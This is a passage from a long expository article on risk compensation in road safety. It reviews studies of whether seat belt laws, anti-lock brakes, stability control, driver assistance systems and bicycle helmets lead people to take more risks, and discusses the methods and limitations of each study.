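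The staggered dates let researchers compare each state with itself over time and with other states in the same year. Suppose deaths fall by 8% in a state after it passes a law, and by 3% over the same period in states that changed nothing. Researchers would attribute about 5 percentage points of the fall to the law. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of anything that changed equally everywhere, such as a national recession. A local change at the same time as the law, such as a crackdown on drunk driving, could still distort the estimate.

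Cohen and Einav used this design on data from 1983 to 1997 and added records of how many people wore belts. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody drive worse. This had distorted the results of some earlier studies. To avoid the problem, Cohen and Einav first estimated how much each law raised belt use, then estimated how deaths changed with the part of belt use that the laws explained. This method works as long as the laws affected deaths only by getting more people to wear belts.

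A secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and a primary law by about 22. Each extra percentage point saved an estimated 136 lives a year nationwide. Cohen and Einav looked for bolder driving by examining deaths among non-occupants (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). A car's seat belt cannot protect non-occupants, so it can affect them only by changing how drivers behave. If belts make drivers bolder, more non-occupants should die, but Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant rise. They could reproduce some earlier findings of bolder driving, but these disappeared when they accounted for people's tendency to buckle up when driving is more dangerous.

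*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimates and then added data up to 2019. During the added years, 21 states upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. Across the paper's main analyses, primary laws reduced the death rate among car occupants by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method.

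They also checked whether deaths had already been falling faster in the states that were about to pass primary laws, and found that the occupant death rate followed the same path as elsewhere until the law took effect. It then fell by about 5% in the first year and by 8 to 9% after four or more years. If drivers had offset more of the benefit as they got used to their belts, the benefit would have shrunk over time instead of growing.

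The standard method can use states that passed a law early as a comparison for states that passed one later. If the early laws are still reducing deaths, they distort the comparison. Anderson and colleagues therefore also compared the states that passed each kind of law with only those that never did. The benefit of primary laws remained about the same, but the benefit of secondary laws almost vanished.

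### Did more people die outside the car?

In their main analyses, Anderson and colleagues found no detectable change in non-occupant deaths, but some of their alternative analyses did find a rise.

| Analysis | Change in non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|
| Main analyses, to 1997 and to 2019 | None detectable |
| Death rates on a logarithmic scale, to 1997 | Rise under primary laws |
| Same analysis, to 2019 | Rise no longer statistically significant |
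| Logarithmic scale, compared only with states that never passed the law | Rise under secondary laws |
| States weighted by population | Rise after upgrades to primary laws, in three of four versions |

The population-weighted result is the most serious challenge to the main finding. Without weights, a small state counts as much as a large one, while weighting brings the estimate closer to the effect on the average American and makes it depend mostly on a few large states. Anderson and colleagues mention the weighted result only in a footnote, where they call it consistent with risk compensation.

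The rise in deaths outside the car deserves more attention than that, partly because upgrading to a primary law also brought no detectable further fall in occupant deaths. If upgrades made more people wear belts, those people should have been safer. Bolder driving could explain both results, but so could something else, such as roads becoming more dangerous for unrelated reasons in the large states that upgraded. The four versions also use much of the same data, so three positive results are weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

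Even if non-occupant deaths did rise, the rise would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of primary laws as a whole. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year. A 5% fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives, so non-occupant deaths would have to rise by 35% to cancel it. The main analyses would probably have detected a rise of that size. The same argument does not apply to the upgrades, because they did not clearly save occupants' lives, which could have offset extra deaths outside the car.

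Non-occupant deaths are also an incomplete measure of bolder driving. A driver who speeds on a motorway mostly endangers people in other cars, whose deaths count as occupant deaths. If belts save ten occupants while bolder driving kills three other occupants, occupant deaths fall by seven and non-occupant deaths don't rise, so the statistics show no sign of compensation. Death counts also leave out minor crashes. Cohen and Einav cite one earlier study that found fewer deaths per accident after a belt law but significantly more accidents.

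### Why belts saved fewer lives than expected

Comparing the number of lives belts saved with the number expected is one way to look for the hidden part of the offset. The federal government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated about 1,500 to 3,000. If the federal estimate is correct for drivers who don't change how they drive, the offset would be between 46% and 73%.

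Much of that gap may exist because the people who start wearing belts when a law requires it tend to be the more cautious ones. They crash less often, so belting them saves fewer lives than belting average drivers. The most reckless drivers stay unbelted and continue to die in crashes. Researchers call this selective recruitment, and in the death totals it can look just like risk compensation even if no one drives differently.

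In the 1991 chapter on the Science Serving Society website, Evans concluded that deaths had fallen by about as much as expected after allowing for selective recruitment and realistic changes in belt use. Evans put drivers' response to compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where −1 means their behaviour cancelled the whole benefit. On this estimate, their behaviour cancelled at most a tenth of the benefit and may have added up to a fifth to it. The range is Evans's judgement of the evidence, not a calculated margin of error.

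### How belted drivers behave

Evans also drew on direct observation of drivers. In field studies, drivers who wore belts because the law required it behaved no differently from how non-wearers were estimated to behave. When researchers had drivers on a test track start or stop wearing a belt, neither change systematically affected their speed. Evans thought that belts might even make people slightly more careful, because fastening one reminds them that a crash is possible.

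This evidence is more direct than death statistics, but drivers on a test track know they are being watched, and a session may be too short for new habits to form. Speed is also only one way to take risks. A belted driver might keep the same speed but follow other cars more closely or go out in worse weather.

People can respond when a change in protection is obvious. The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, gives an example in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. On a family drive in the early 1990s, Henderson's daughter, then about seven, wanted to unbuckle to get a book from a suitcase in the back. Henderson let her, but slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely. In an old thought experiment, the steering wheel has a spear pointing at the driver's heart, which would make nearly everyone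 drive more gently.

We can't tell from either example how much ordinary belt use changes driving. Henderson was reacting to a brief, unusual danger to a child, while most drivers fasten their belts out of habit and then have little reason to think about them. The spear is also a far larger and more visible change than a belt.

### Peltzman's later view

By 2016, Peltzman was calling the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and saying he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. But he still thought it had given a provocative answer to a good question. In his view, critics accepted that people respond to safety rules and disagreed only about how much they respond in particular cases. He had never opposed wearing seat belts and called it "ridiculous" to think otherwise.

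Peltzman later described his findings differently. In 1975, he wrote that national trends suggested the rules had saved occupants at the expense of pedestrians. In the interview with Chicago Booth Review, he said that accidents had become more common but less harmful, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. The main results from the state belt laws fit neither account, since occupant deaths fell and non-occupant deaths did not clearly rise. But they do not directly refute Peltzman, because he studied a package of equipment in new cars, not laws about wearing belts.

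Peltzman also continued to argue that safety might have improved without regulation. In a lecture published as *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (Peltzman, 2007), he said that unregulated progress often brings a rule's intended benefits, only more slowly. If so, a rule can have little lasting effect even when nobody takes more risks in response.

### Why racing drivers may respond more

Motor racing offers a stronger sign of bolder driving. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, made drivers wear a device that restrains the head and neck in a crash. According to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which the Fraser Institute quotes, the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race.

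Whether this counts as a large offset depends on the measure. The restraint was meant to prevent serious injuries and prevented nearly all of them, so very little of that benefit was lost. But a restraint doesn't prevent crashes, so if the rule caused the extra crashes, it did so entirely by changing how people drove. More crashes also mean more wrecked cars and more danger to anyone the restraint doesn't protect.

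Trammell expected more compensation in racing because racing rewards speed, and this is a plausible reason for the difference from ordinary roads. A commuter who takes a risk to go faster may save a few seconds and then wait at the next traffic light. Commuters also risk being fined or hitting a pedestrian, which aren't much of a concern on a race track.

But racing drivers differ from commuters in other ways too. They crash far more often, so they have more reason to think about how a restraint would protect them. They also drive so close together that slightly bolder driving may cause many more collisions. Comparing races could help separate these explanations. If rewards are the explanation, the restraint should have increased crashes most in races where gaining a place was worth the most money or points.

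## Why did stability control save more lives than anti-lock brakes?

Unlike seat belts, anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control are error-reducing measures, which help a driver keep control and avoid a crash. If drivers mainly offset safety gains that they can feel while driving, as Evans expected, both systems should lose more of their benefit than belts did. In the United States, anti-lock brakes reduced crashes but had almost no net effect on fatal ones, while stability control prevented a large share of the deadliest kind of crash. Bolder driving may explain some of that difference, but the two systems also prevent different crashes and require different actions from the driver.

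### What the two systems do

In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead and the driver cannot steer. If the rear wheels lock, the car may spin. An anti-lock system detects that a wheel is about to lock, releases the brake on that wheel and reapplies it, many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly, and can steer while braking.

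Anti-lock brakes did very well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, reports that the vehicle never slewed sideways in 494 straight-line emergency stops with working anti-lock brakes on all four wheels. With the system switched off, vehicles slewed in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery surface. Anti-lock brakes shortened stops by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and by only 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels pile up stones that help slow the car. The test drivers were experts who knew how to use the brakes.

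Electronic stability control includes the anti-lock hardware but can act even when the driver isn't braking. It compares the course the driver is steering with the way the car is moving. If the car begins to slide off that course, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back. It can do this before the driver notices the slide.

### The Munich taxis

The best-known evidence that drivers offset better brakes comes from Munich, where Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment avoids the problem that riskier drivers may be more likely to buy better brakes when they choose their own cars. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. An analysis of earlier German crashes had predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would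 prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

According to Wilde, who used the result to support risk homeostasis, the company's taxis had 747 accidents in the three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers caused somewhat fewer accidents but were clearly more often in accidents that others caused.

The researchers also hid accelerometers in ten taxis with anti-lock brakes and ten without, and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. Observers then rode as passengers on 113 trips along a set route, without knowing which brakes each taxi had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, held their lane less accurately, merged less smoothly and had more conflicts with other traffic. They also drove faster at one of the four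 points where observers noted the speed.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl described six forms of compensation. In one, drivers paid less attention because they felt safer. In another, they overestimated how safe they were under certain conditions. Evans's chapter on the Science Serving Society website may describe an example, in which drivers seemed to reduce their caution on snow and ice by more than anti-lock brakes justified.

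Evans and Wilde disagree about how much of the benefit was lost. Wilde reports that accidents were equally severe in both groups, which would mean all of it was lost. Evans reports that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, so the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected.

The accident count can't rule out a benefit from anti-lock brakes. If the 747 accidents came from two groups of similar size, chance alone could have moved the ratio between them by about 15% in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a true reduction of 6%, which is what Kahane and Dang later found for American cars. The evidence that the drivers behaved differently is stronger than the evidence that they lost the whole benefit of the brakes.

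The extra accidents that were someone else's fault could also have happened without drivers taking more risks, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared seven General Motors models from the last year without anti-lock brakes and the first year with them. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Following closely and braking late would further increase the risk of being hit from behind.

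### Closer following in Oslo, and no benefit in Washington State

In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Norway. They predicted that drivers would compensate more for anti-lock brakes, which prevent accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. They used video of traffic heading for Oslo airport to measure how 213 taxis were driven, then asked the drivers on arrival what equipment their taxis had. The taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. However, the researchers did not assign the brakes at random, so drivers who already followed closely may have been more likely to have them.

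Winston, Maheshri and Mannering used records of individual drivers in Washington State to avoid the weaknesses of national totals. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes, yet neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. The evidence is indirect because the study measured outcomes, not how people drove. Airbags are not designed to prevent collisions, and anti-lock brakes could fail to help if drivers used them wrongly, even if nobody drove any faster.

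### Drivers who did not change

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) directly tested whether people drove more boldly with anti-lock brakes. The researchers lent identical cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months each. The anti-lock brakes worked for one month. For the other, the researchers disabled them by removing a fuse and hid every logo and dashboard light that would have revealed the system. The drivers thought they were helping to test recording equipment.

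The cars recorded speed, acceleration, steering, distance from the vehicle ahead and lane changes. None of these differed significantly between the two months. The same instruments detected differences between younger and older drivers, so the method could pick up effects of that size. But a sample of 12 drivers could easily miss a small change.

A larger roadside study by NHTSA measured the speed of passing cars and used their number plates to identify their brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with drivers responding to the brakes by driving no faster or only very slightly faster.

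Mazzae and colleagues also describe an earlier track experiment with 80 drivers that did find bolder driving. Half of the drivers had anti-lock brakes and heard about their benefits. Those who had also practised emergency stops drove faster.

These findings may all be correct, because the drivers differed in how well they knew the brakes. The people on the track had just felt the system work. Munich taxi drivers worked in city traffic through the winter and must have felt it often. Most ordinary drivers seldom feel it. In another NHTSA experiment, researchers suddenly moved a foam car into the path of drivers on a dry test track, and 69% did not brake hard enough to activate the anti-lock system or lock the wheels. In a national telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

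### More cars left the road

Kahane and Dang used data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the effect of anti-lock brakes on crashes, comparing cars of the same models with and without them. For each group, they divided the number of crashes that the brakes might influence by the number that the brakes could hardly affect, such as those where the car was hit while stopped. This corrects for differences in how much people drove.

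Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and vans. Fatal crashes fell by 1% for cars and rose by 1% for light trucks, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

The near-zero figure for cars combines large effects in opposite directions. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%. On wet, snowy or icy roads, fatal collisions with other vehicles in which the car's driver was at fault fell by 12%. But fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road rose by 9%, and on wet, snowy or icy roads they rose by 34%. Two earlier studies, using data from 1989 to 1995, each found a 28% rise.

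If drivers had simply become bolder everywhere, fatal collisions with pedestrians probably would not have fallen so much. Compensation could still explain the pattern if drivers mainly took bends faster or trusted the brakes too much on slippery roads. NHTSA investigated this explanation, among others, in the 1990s and found little evidence for it. Kahane and Dang did not claim to have a convincing explanation of their own.

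### Were drivers using the brakes wrongly?

Anti-lock brakes vibrate and make a noise when they activate. A driver who does not expect this may lift off the pedal, and one who learned on older brakes may pump it. Either reaction loses much of the benefit. In the mid-1990s, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began a campaign to teach drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer".

The timing fits this explanation, since the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes was much smaller after 1995. Better equipment does not seem to explain the change, because newer and older designs of anti-lock brakes showed similar increases in the later data.

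Kahane and Dang describe work by Harless and Hoffer showing that, from 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with the brakes were in 11% fewer. The excess among drinking drivers was gone by 1996 to 1998. Harless and Hoffer thought that drinkers had been especially slow to learn how to use the system. Drinking drivers also take more risks in general, so boldness could explain their early crashes, but it is harder to see why that boldness would disappear within a few years.

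Broughton and Baughan (2000) tested the effect of knowledge more directly in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*. They sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars in Britain, asking what the owners knew about anti-lock brakes, including how to use them. They received 20,973 usable replies, which reported 1,684 accidents, and adjusted the accident rates for age, sex, experience, mileage and type of road.

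Overall, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about 3% fewer accidents, which could easily be chance. The effect varied greatly between groups:

| Drivers with anti-lock brakes | Accidents compared with similar drivers without them | Effect of knowledge about the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Men up to 55 | 16% fewer | Those who knew nothing had about as many accidents; those who knew something tended to have fewer |
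| Men over 55 | 10% more, could be chance | Even the best informed tended to have more |
| Women | 18% more, could just be chance | The best informed had about as many |

In every group, drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer accidents the more they knew about the brakes. Compensation alone would suggest the reverse, since someone who has never heard of a system cannot drive faster because of it. The finding therefore supports misuse as part of the explanation. But people who know how their brakes work may also be more careful or have more realistic ideas of what the brakes can do. Knowledge did not remove the excess accidents among older men, and Broughton and Baughan suggest that some drivers may have trouble pressing the pedal hard enough. Only 26% of the owners returned a usable questionnaire, and they reported their own accidents.

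*Antilock braking system effectiveness in prevention of road traffic crashes in Iran* also found that drivers knew little about ABS and that overall crash rates were no different between cars with and without it. The study could not establish whether misuse of the brakes or careless driving explained the lack of difference.

Some of the harm may have come from drivers who followed the campaign's advice. A car with locked wheels slides straight on even if the driver turns the steering wheel. Anti-lock brakes let the driver steer while braking hard, so a panicked turn may take the car off the road. In NHTSA's simulator and track tests, drivers did steer too much in emergencies, but few of them ran off the road.

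Kahane and Dang point out that even moderate steering can be dangerous on a wet road. Hard braking uses up most of a tyre's grip, so if the driver also steers, the tyres may slip and the car may begin to rotate. Stability control can stop this rotation, but anti-lock brakes usually can't.

### What stability control added

Kahane and Dang compare their results for anti-lock brakes with NHTSA's 2007 estimates for stability control. Those estimates measure the further change from adding stability control to vehicles that already had anti-lock brakes.

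| Type of crash | Anti-lock brakes, cars | Stability control, cars | Anti-lock brakes, light trucks | Stability control, light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −6% | −8% | −8% | −10% |
| All run-off-road crashes | +1% | −45% | −11% | −72% |
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −14% | +1% | −28% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | −36% | +6% | −70% |

NHTSA later estimated that stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes, mainly rollovers and impacts with fixed objects, by 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks. These percentages do not apply to all road deaths.

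Stability control reduced total crashes by only slightly more than anti-lock brakes did (first row of the table). It saved many more lives because it prevented vehicles from spinning, rolling over or sliding into trees, and such crashes are often fatal. Anti-lock brakes mostly prevented collisions with other vehicles, many of them minor, and were followed by more run-off-road crashes. So much of the difference in lives saved would exist even if drivers had responded to both systems in the same way.

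Drivers may have offset some of stability control's benefit even though the benefit was large. If the system would have prevented 50% of fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with no change in driving, the actual 36% would imply that drivers offset 28% of the benefit. The results do rule out a full offset, at least over the first years of the system's use.

### Does a driver have to notice?

There are good reasons to expect drivers to respond only slightly to stability control. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* summarises the conclusions of an OECD expert group that reviewed earlier research on how drivers adapt to safety measures. The group concluded that drivers can adapt only if they perceive a measure's effect or hear about it. They are more likely to become bolder if they get direct feedback, if the measure makes faster or more extreme driving possible, and if it makes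 them feel safer. Drivers who enjoy thrills respond more strongly.

Stability control meets few of these conditions in normal driving. It does nothing until the car starts to slide, and many drivers may go for months or years without a slide. When it does act, it may slow the car, so it is little use for getting somewhere faster. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* similarly notes that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windscreens do not. Evans gives the example of strengthening beams hidden inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about and so can hardly respond to.

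But noticing a device is not enough to make people bolder. Drivers fasten a seat belt on every trip, yet they seem to respond very little to a benefit they would feel only in a crash. With better brakes or grippier tyres, a driver can take the next bend a little faster, find that nothing bad happens, and do it again. Drivers are probably most likely to offset a gain they can easily test like this.

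Drivers can easily imagine the benefit of anti-lock brakes but find it hard to test. Many people believed the brakes greatly shortened stopping distances, though on dry roads they hardly do. Some owners in NHTSA's telephone survey thought the brakes let them follow other cars more closely. A driver who acts on such a belief gives up more safety than the brakes provide, and may not find out until an emergency.

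Comparing the two systems can't show how much of the difference is due to whether drivers notice the benefit, because stability control also works without any help from the driver, who can't misuse it by lifting off the brake pedal as with anti-lock brakes. A better test would give two groups identical cars with stability control, let only one group feel it work on a skid pad, and compare how both drove over the following months. If the skid-pad group drove faster on wet roads, that would be good evidence that drivers must notice a gain in safety before they offset it.

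### Newer driver assistance

Adaptive cruise control is much easier to notice. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it but slows down for traffic ahead. In a study published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2021, drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on motorways while using this system or a version that also steered. The system makes it easy to hold a speed above the limit, but people may also switch it on when they already want to drive fast, so feeling safer may not explain the whole difference.

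Who drives the car matters as well. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) examined a year of Israeli records and found that cars with any of three safety systems received more speeding tickets. The link held only for cars that also had parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of a general tendency to break rules. This suggests an average offset may combine a strong response from a few drivers with almost none from the rest.

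Automatic emergency braking is more like stability control, since it acts at the last moment, when the driver has failed to brake. In January 2025 PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reported that automatic braking had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. Any growth in drivers' reliance on the system was too small to cancel the improvements in the technology. Pedestrian-detecting systems reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%, so a much smaller increase in drivers' boldness could cancel that benefit.

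## Do helmets make people take more risks?

A bicycle helmet is a protective measure, like a seat belt, so if people mainly offset safety gains they can test as they go, cyclists should respond only slightly to helmets. But other road users can see a helmet, so they may respond to it too.

Opponents of helmet laws often argue that bolder behaviour cancels out the protection helmets give. The argument can rest on any of three independent claims: that cyclists ride more dangerously in a helmet, that wearing a helmet makes people more willing to take risks even where it cannot protect them, or that drivers take less care around cyclists who wear one.

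### Who chooses to wear a helmet

The easiest way to study helmets is to compare people who wear them with people who don't. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed many such comparisons in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, and in most of them wearers appear more careful. Among 22,814 Spanish cyclists in injury crashes, those who had committed a traffic violation had 37% lower odds of wearing a helmet. Among Australian cyclists hit by motor vehicles, those without helmets were more likely to have disobeyed a traffic signal or sign, or been drinking.

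These comparisons are weak evidence of how helmets affect behavior, because cautious people may be more likely to choose to wear them, a problem called self-selection. In a survey of Spanish secondary students, 36% of those who wore seat belts in their parents' car also wore bicycle helmets, compared with 7% of those who did not. Wearing a bicycle helmet is very unlikely to make a teenager wear a seat belt, so both habits probably come from caution or strict parents.

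Self-selection can hide risk compensation. Suppose cautious cyclists all wear helmets and run 12 red lights a year, but would run only 10 without them. Reckless cyclists never wear helmets and run 20. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that wearers run fewer red lights, even though wearing a helmet makes each of them run two more.

It can also make cyclists seem to compensate when they don't. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, studied everyday cycling in Germany and found no link between helmets and speed after accounting for trip length. They suggest that cyclists who expect to ride fast know this is riskier, so they put on a helmet.

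The same problem affects a much-cited result from Bordeaux. Constant, Messiah and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists*, randomly assigned people who borrowed bicycles to receive a free helmet, information about helmets, both or neither. A later analysis of 1,798 of these cyclists found that men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h. Women showed no difference, and among men it appeared only in places where cyclists were slow on average. The speed analysis compared men who chose to wear a helmet with men who did not, rather than the randomly assigned groups. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, criticised both the conclusion of the speed analysis and the papers that repeated it uncritically.

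A helmet law reduces the problem because it puts helmets on people who would not have chosen them. In New South Wales, Australia, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 or over rose from 25% to 77% between 1990 and 1991, when a law came in. Observers found that cyclists then obeyed traffic rules slightly more often. This is evidence against a large increase in rule-breaking, though some of the less careful cyclists may have stopped cycling instead of buying a helmet.

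### Riding the same hill with and without a helmet

Testing the same people with and without a helmet avoids self-selection. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had 35 volunteers in Oslo ride 0.4 km downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one and said it felt riskier. The others rode at the same speed both times and noticed no difference in risk.

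In a follow-up, 13 people rode with both hands on the handlebars and then with only one. They felt less safe with one hand and slowed down. Riders therefore do slow down on a hill when they feel a crash has become more likely, which makes the lack of any change in speed among the non-wearers more informative.

Fyhri and Phillips repeated the helmet comparison in 2013 with 27 people and had them all ride one-handed to make any effect easier to see. Again, only the regular wearers changed their speed.

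Phillips and colleagues thought their results fitted risk compensation and gave some support to people who urge caution about helmet laws. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count both experiments as evidence against risk compensation. They argue that slowing down without a helmet does not show that anyone speeds up after putting one on.

Two explanations fit the results. Regular wearers may have come to ride faster over months of trusting their helmets. Or they may always have ridden at the same speed, and slowed down in the experiment only because they felt exposed without a helmet, much as David Henderson slowed down when his daughter unbuckled her seat belt. New wearers would eventually offset some of the benefit of a helmet under the first explanation, but not under the second.

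To tell these apart, researchers have to give helmets to people who don't usually wear them and wait for a habit to form. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2015), in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*, tried this with about 40 people on a 2.4 km descent. The participants rode it with and without a helmet, wore a helmet on another route for one and a half to two hours, and then repeated the test. They rode faster as they got to know the hill, but getting used to the helmet did not increase their speed further. The journal version is *Risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets* (Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues, 2018).

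Two hours is a short time to form a habit. Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) described a better test, in which half of 40 cyclists who did not wear helmets would wear one on every trip for three weeks while a phone app recorded everyone's speed. This test would measure only speed, so it would miss other risks a helmeted cyclist might take, such as riding on busier roads or in worse weather.

### Eighteen studies against two

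Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies with relevant data. By their count, 18 did not support the idea that helmet use is associated with riskier behaviour, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the 23, helmet wearers behaved more safely than non-wearers.

The count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, which are open to self-selection bias. Only three measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, so the direct evidence on how a helmet changes riding comes from about 100 volunteers in Oslo. In two of those three studies, the researchers interpreted their results as support for compensation.

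But the two supporting studies, both from the same British laboratory, are not evidence that wearers ride more dangerously. One measured gambling on a computer, and the other measured how closely drivers overtook cyclists.

Esmaeilikia and colleagues also infer that helmets probably work better than crash studies suggest, because wearers ride more safely and so have fewer crashes. But this overstates the helmet's effect if wearers were already careful before they bought one, because they would have avoided those crashes anyway.

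A 2023 review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, concluded that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, and that the direction of any such change is unclear. However, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a recent study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who said they did not. This could happen without risk compensation if those who always wear helmets tend to be keen cyclists who ride a lot in traffic.

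### Gambling in a helmet

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether wearing a helmet makes people take more risks when it cannot protect them. They told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, and randomly assigned 39 to wear a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear a baseball cap. Both had an eye tracker attached that recorded nothing.

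Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Every pump earned pretend money, but each balloon was set to burst at a random point between the 1st and 128th pump. Players kept a balloon's money only if they stopped before it burst. On balloons that did not burst, people in helmets averaged 40 pumps and people in caps averaged 31. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, so the average helmet wearer pumped more than about 72% of cap wearers did. Helmet wearers also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences.

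The helmet wearers may have taken more risk, but they were not being reckless, because both groups stopped well short of 64 pumps, the best stopping point in this game. Someone who always stopped at 40 would burst 31% of the balloons, compared with 24% for someone who always stopped at 31, but would expect to earn about 17% more.

Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people bolder by bringing protection to mind without their noticing. Participants' anxiety did not change, and neither cycling experience nor the habit of wearing a helmet was related to how boldly they played. This is puzzling because habit mattered so much on the Oslo hills. Gamble and Walker point out that the Oslo cyclists knew they were riding both with and without a helmet, while each of their own participants wore only one kind of headgear and did not know that it mattered.

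Random assignment is a strength of this experiment, but with 80 people the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.14 to 1.04 standard deviations. Nobody filled in the thrill-seeking questionnaire before putting on the headgear, so a chance surplus of thrill-seekers in the helmet group could explain both results, although chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The experimenter who fitted the headgear also knew who was wearing what. Radun and Lajunen criticised the study's methods in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*.

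Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues tried to repeat and explain the result in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (2019). They tested 40 people, half of them in helmets, and checked more carefully whether anyone had guessed the study's purpose. Participants played a game in which they chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout, such as 6 cents or 5.

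The helmet group chose the riskier gamble about half the time, whatever the alternative was, a pattern Schmidt and colleagues call risk indifference. The control group avoided the riskier gamble more when the alternative was very safe. Against the safest alternative, 49% of the helmet group's choices were risky, compared with 26% of the control group's. The helmet group was not bolder overall, and it scored the same on thrill-seeking. Schmidt and colleagues also recorded weaker activity in the helmet group in a brain rhythm that researchers associate with deliberate control, but people with a weaker rhythm did not choose the riskier gamble more often.

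This experiment did not repeat the main finding, but it is only weak evidence against it. With 40 people, an experiment would miss an effect as large as Gamble and Walker's more than half the time. The games also rewarded risk differently, since pumping further in Gamble and Walker's game raised the expected winnings, while choosing the riskier gamble in this one never did. The control group wore only an electrode cap, while the helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet on top of theirs. Discomfort or distraction could have made the helmet group less attentive to the choices without making them feel protected.

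### Do drivers pass closer?

Researchers checked whether seat belts led to more pedestrian deaths, but a helmet could endanger its own wearer if it leads drivers to pass closer. The cyclist would gain nothing from this, unlike a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt and at least arrives sooner.

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Walker fitted a bicycle with a hidden distance sensor and rode it for 320 km in Salisbury and Bristol, putting a helmet on or taking it off every few kilometres. Over 2,355 passes, drivers left 8.5 cm less space on average when he wore the helmet. The helmet also raised the odds that a pass was in the closest quarter rather than the most distant quarter by 41%.

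Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the same data. When they adjusted for the city, the size of the vehicle and the bicycle's distance from the kerb, the gap shrank to 5.8 cm. By comparison, drivers left 28 cm more space when Walker rode 0.25 m from the kerb than when he rode 1.25 m from it. Whether the helmet made dangerously close passes more common depended on what Olivier and Walter counted as close.

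| A pass counts as close if it is under | Change in the odds of a close pass with a helmet | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | +1% | −67% to +211% |
| 1 m | +13% | −24% to +68% |
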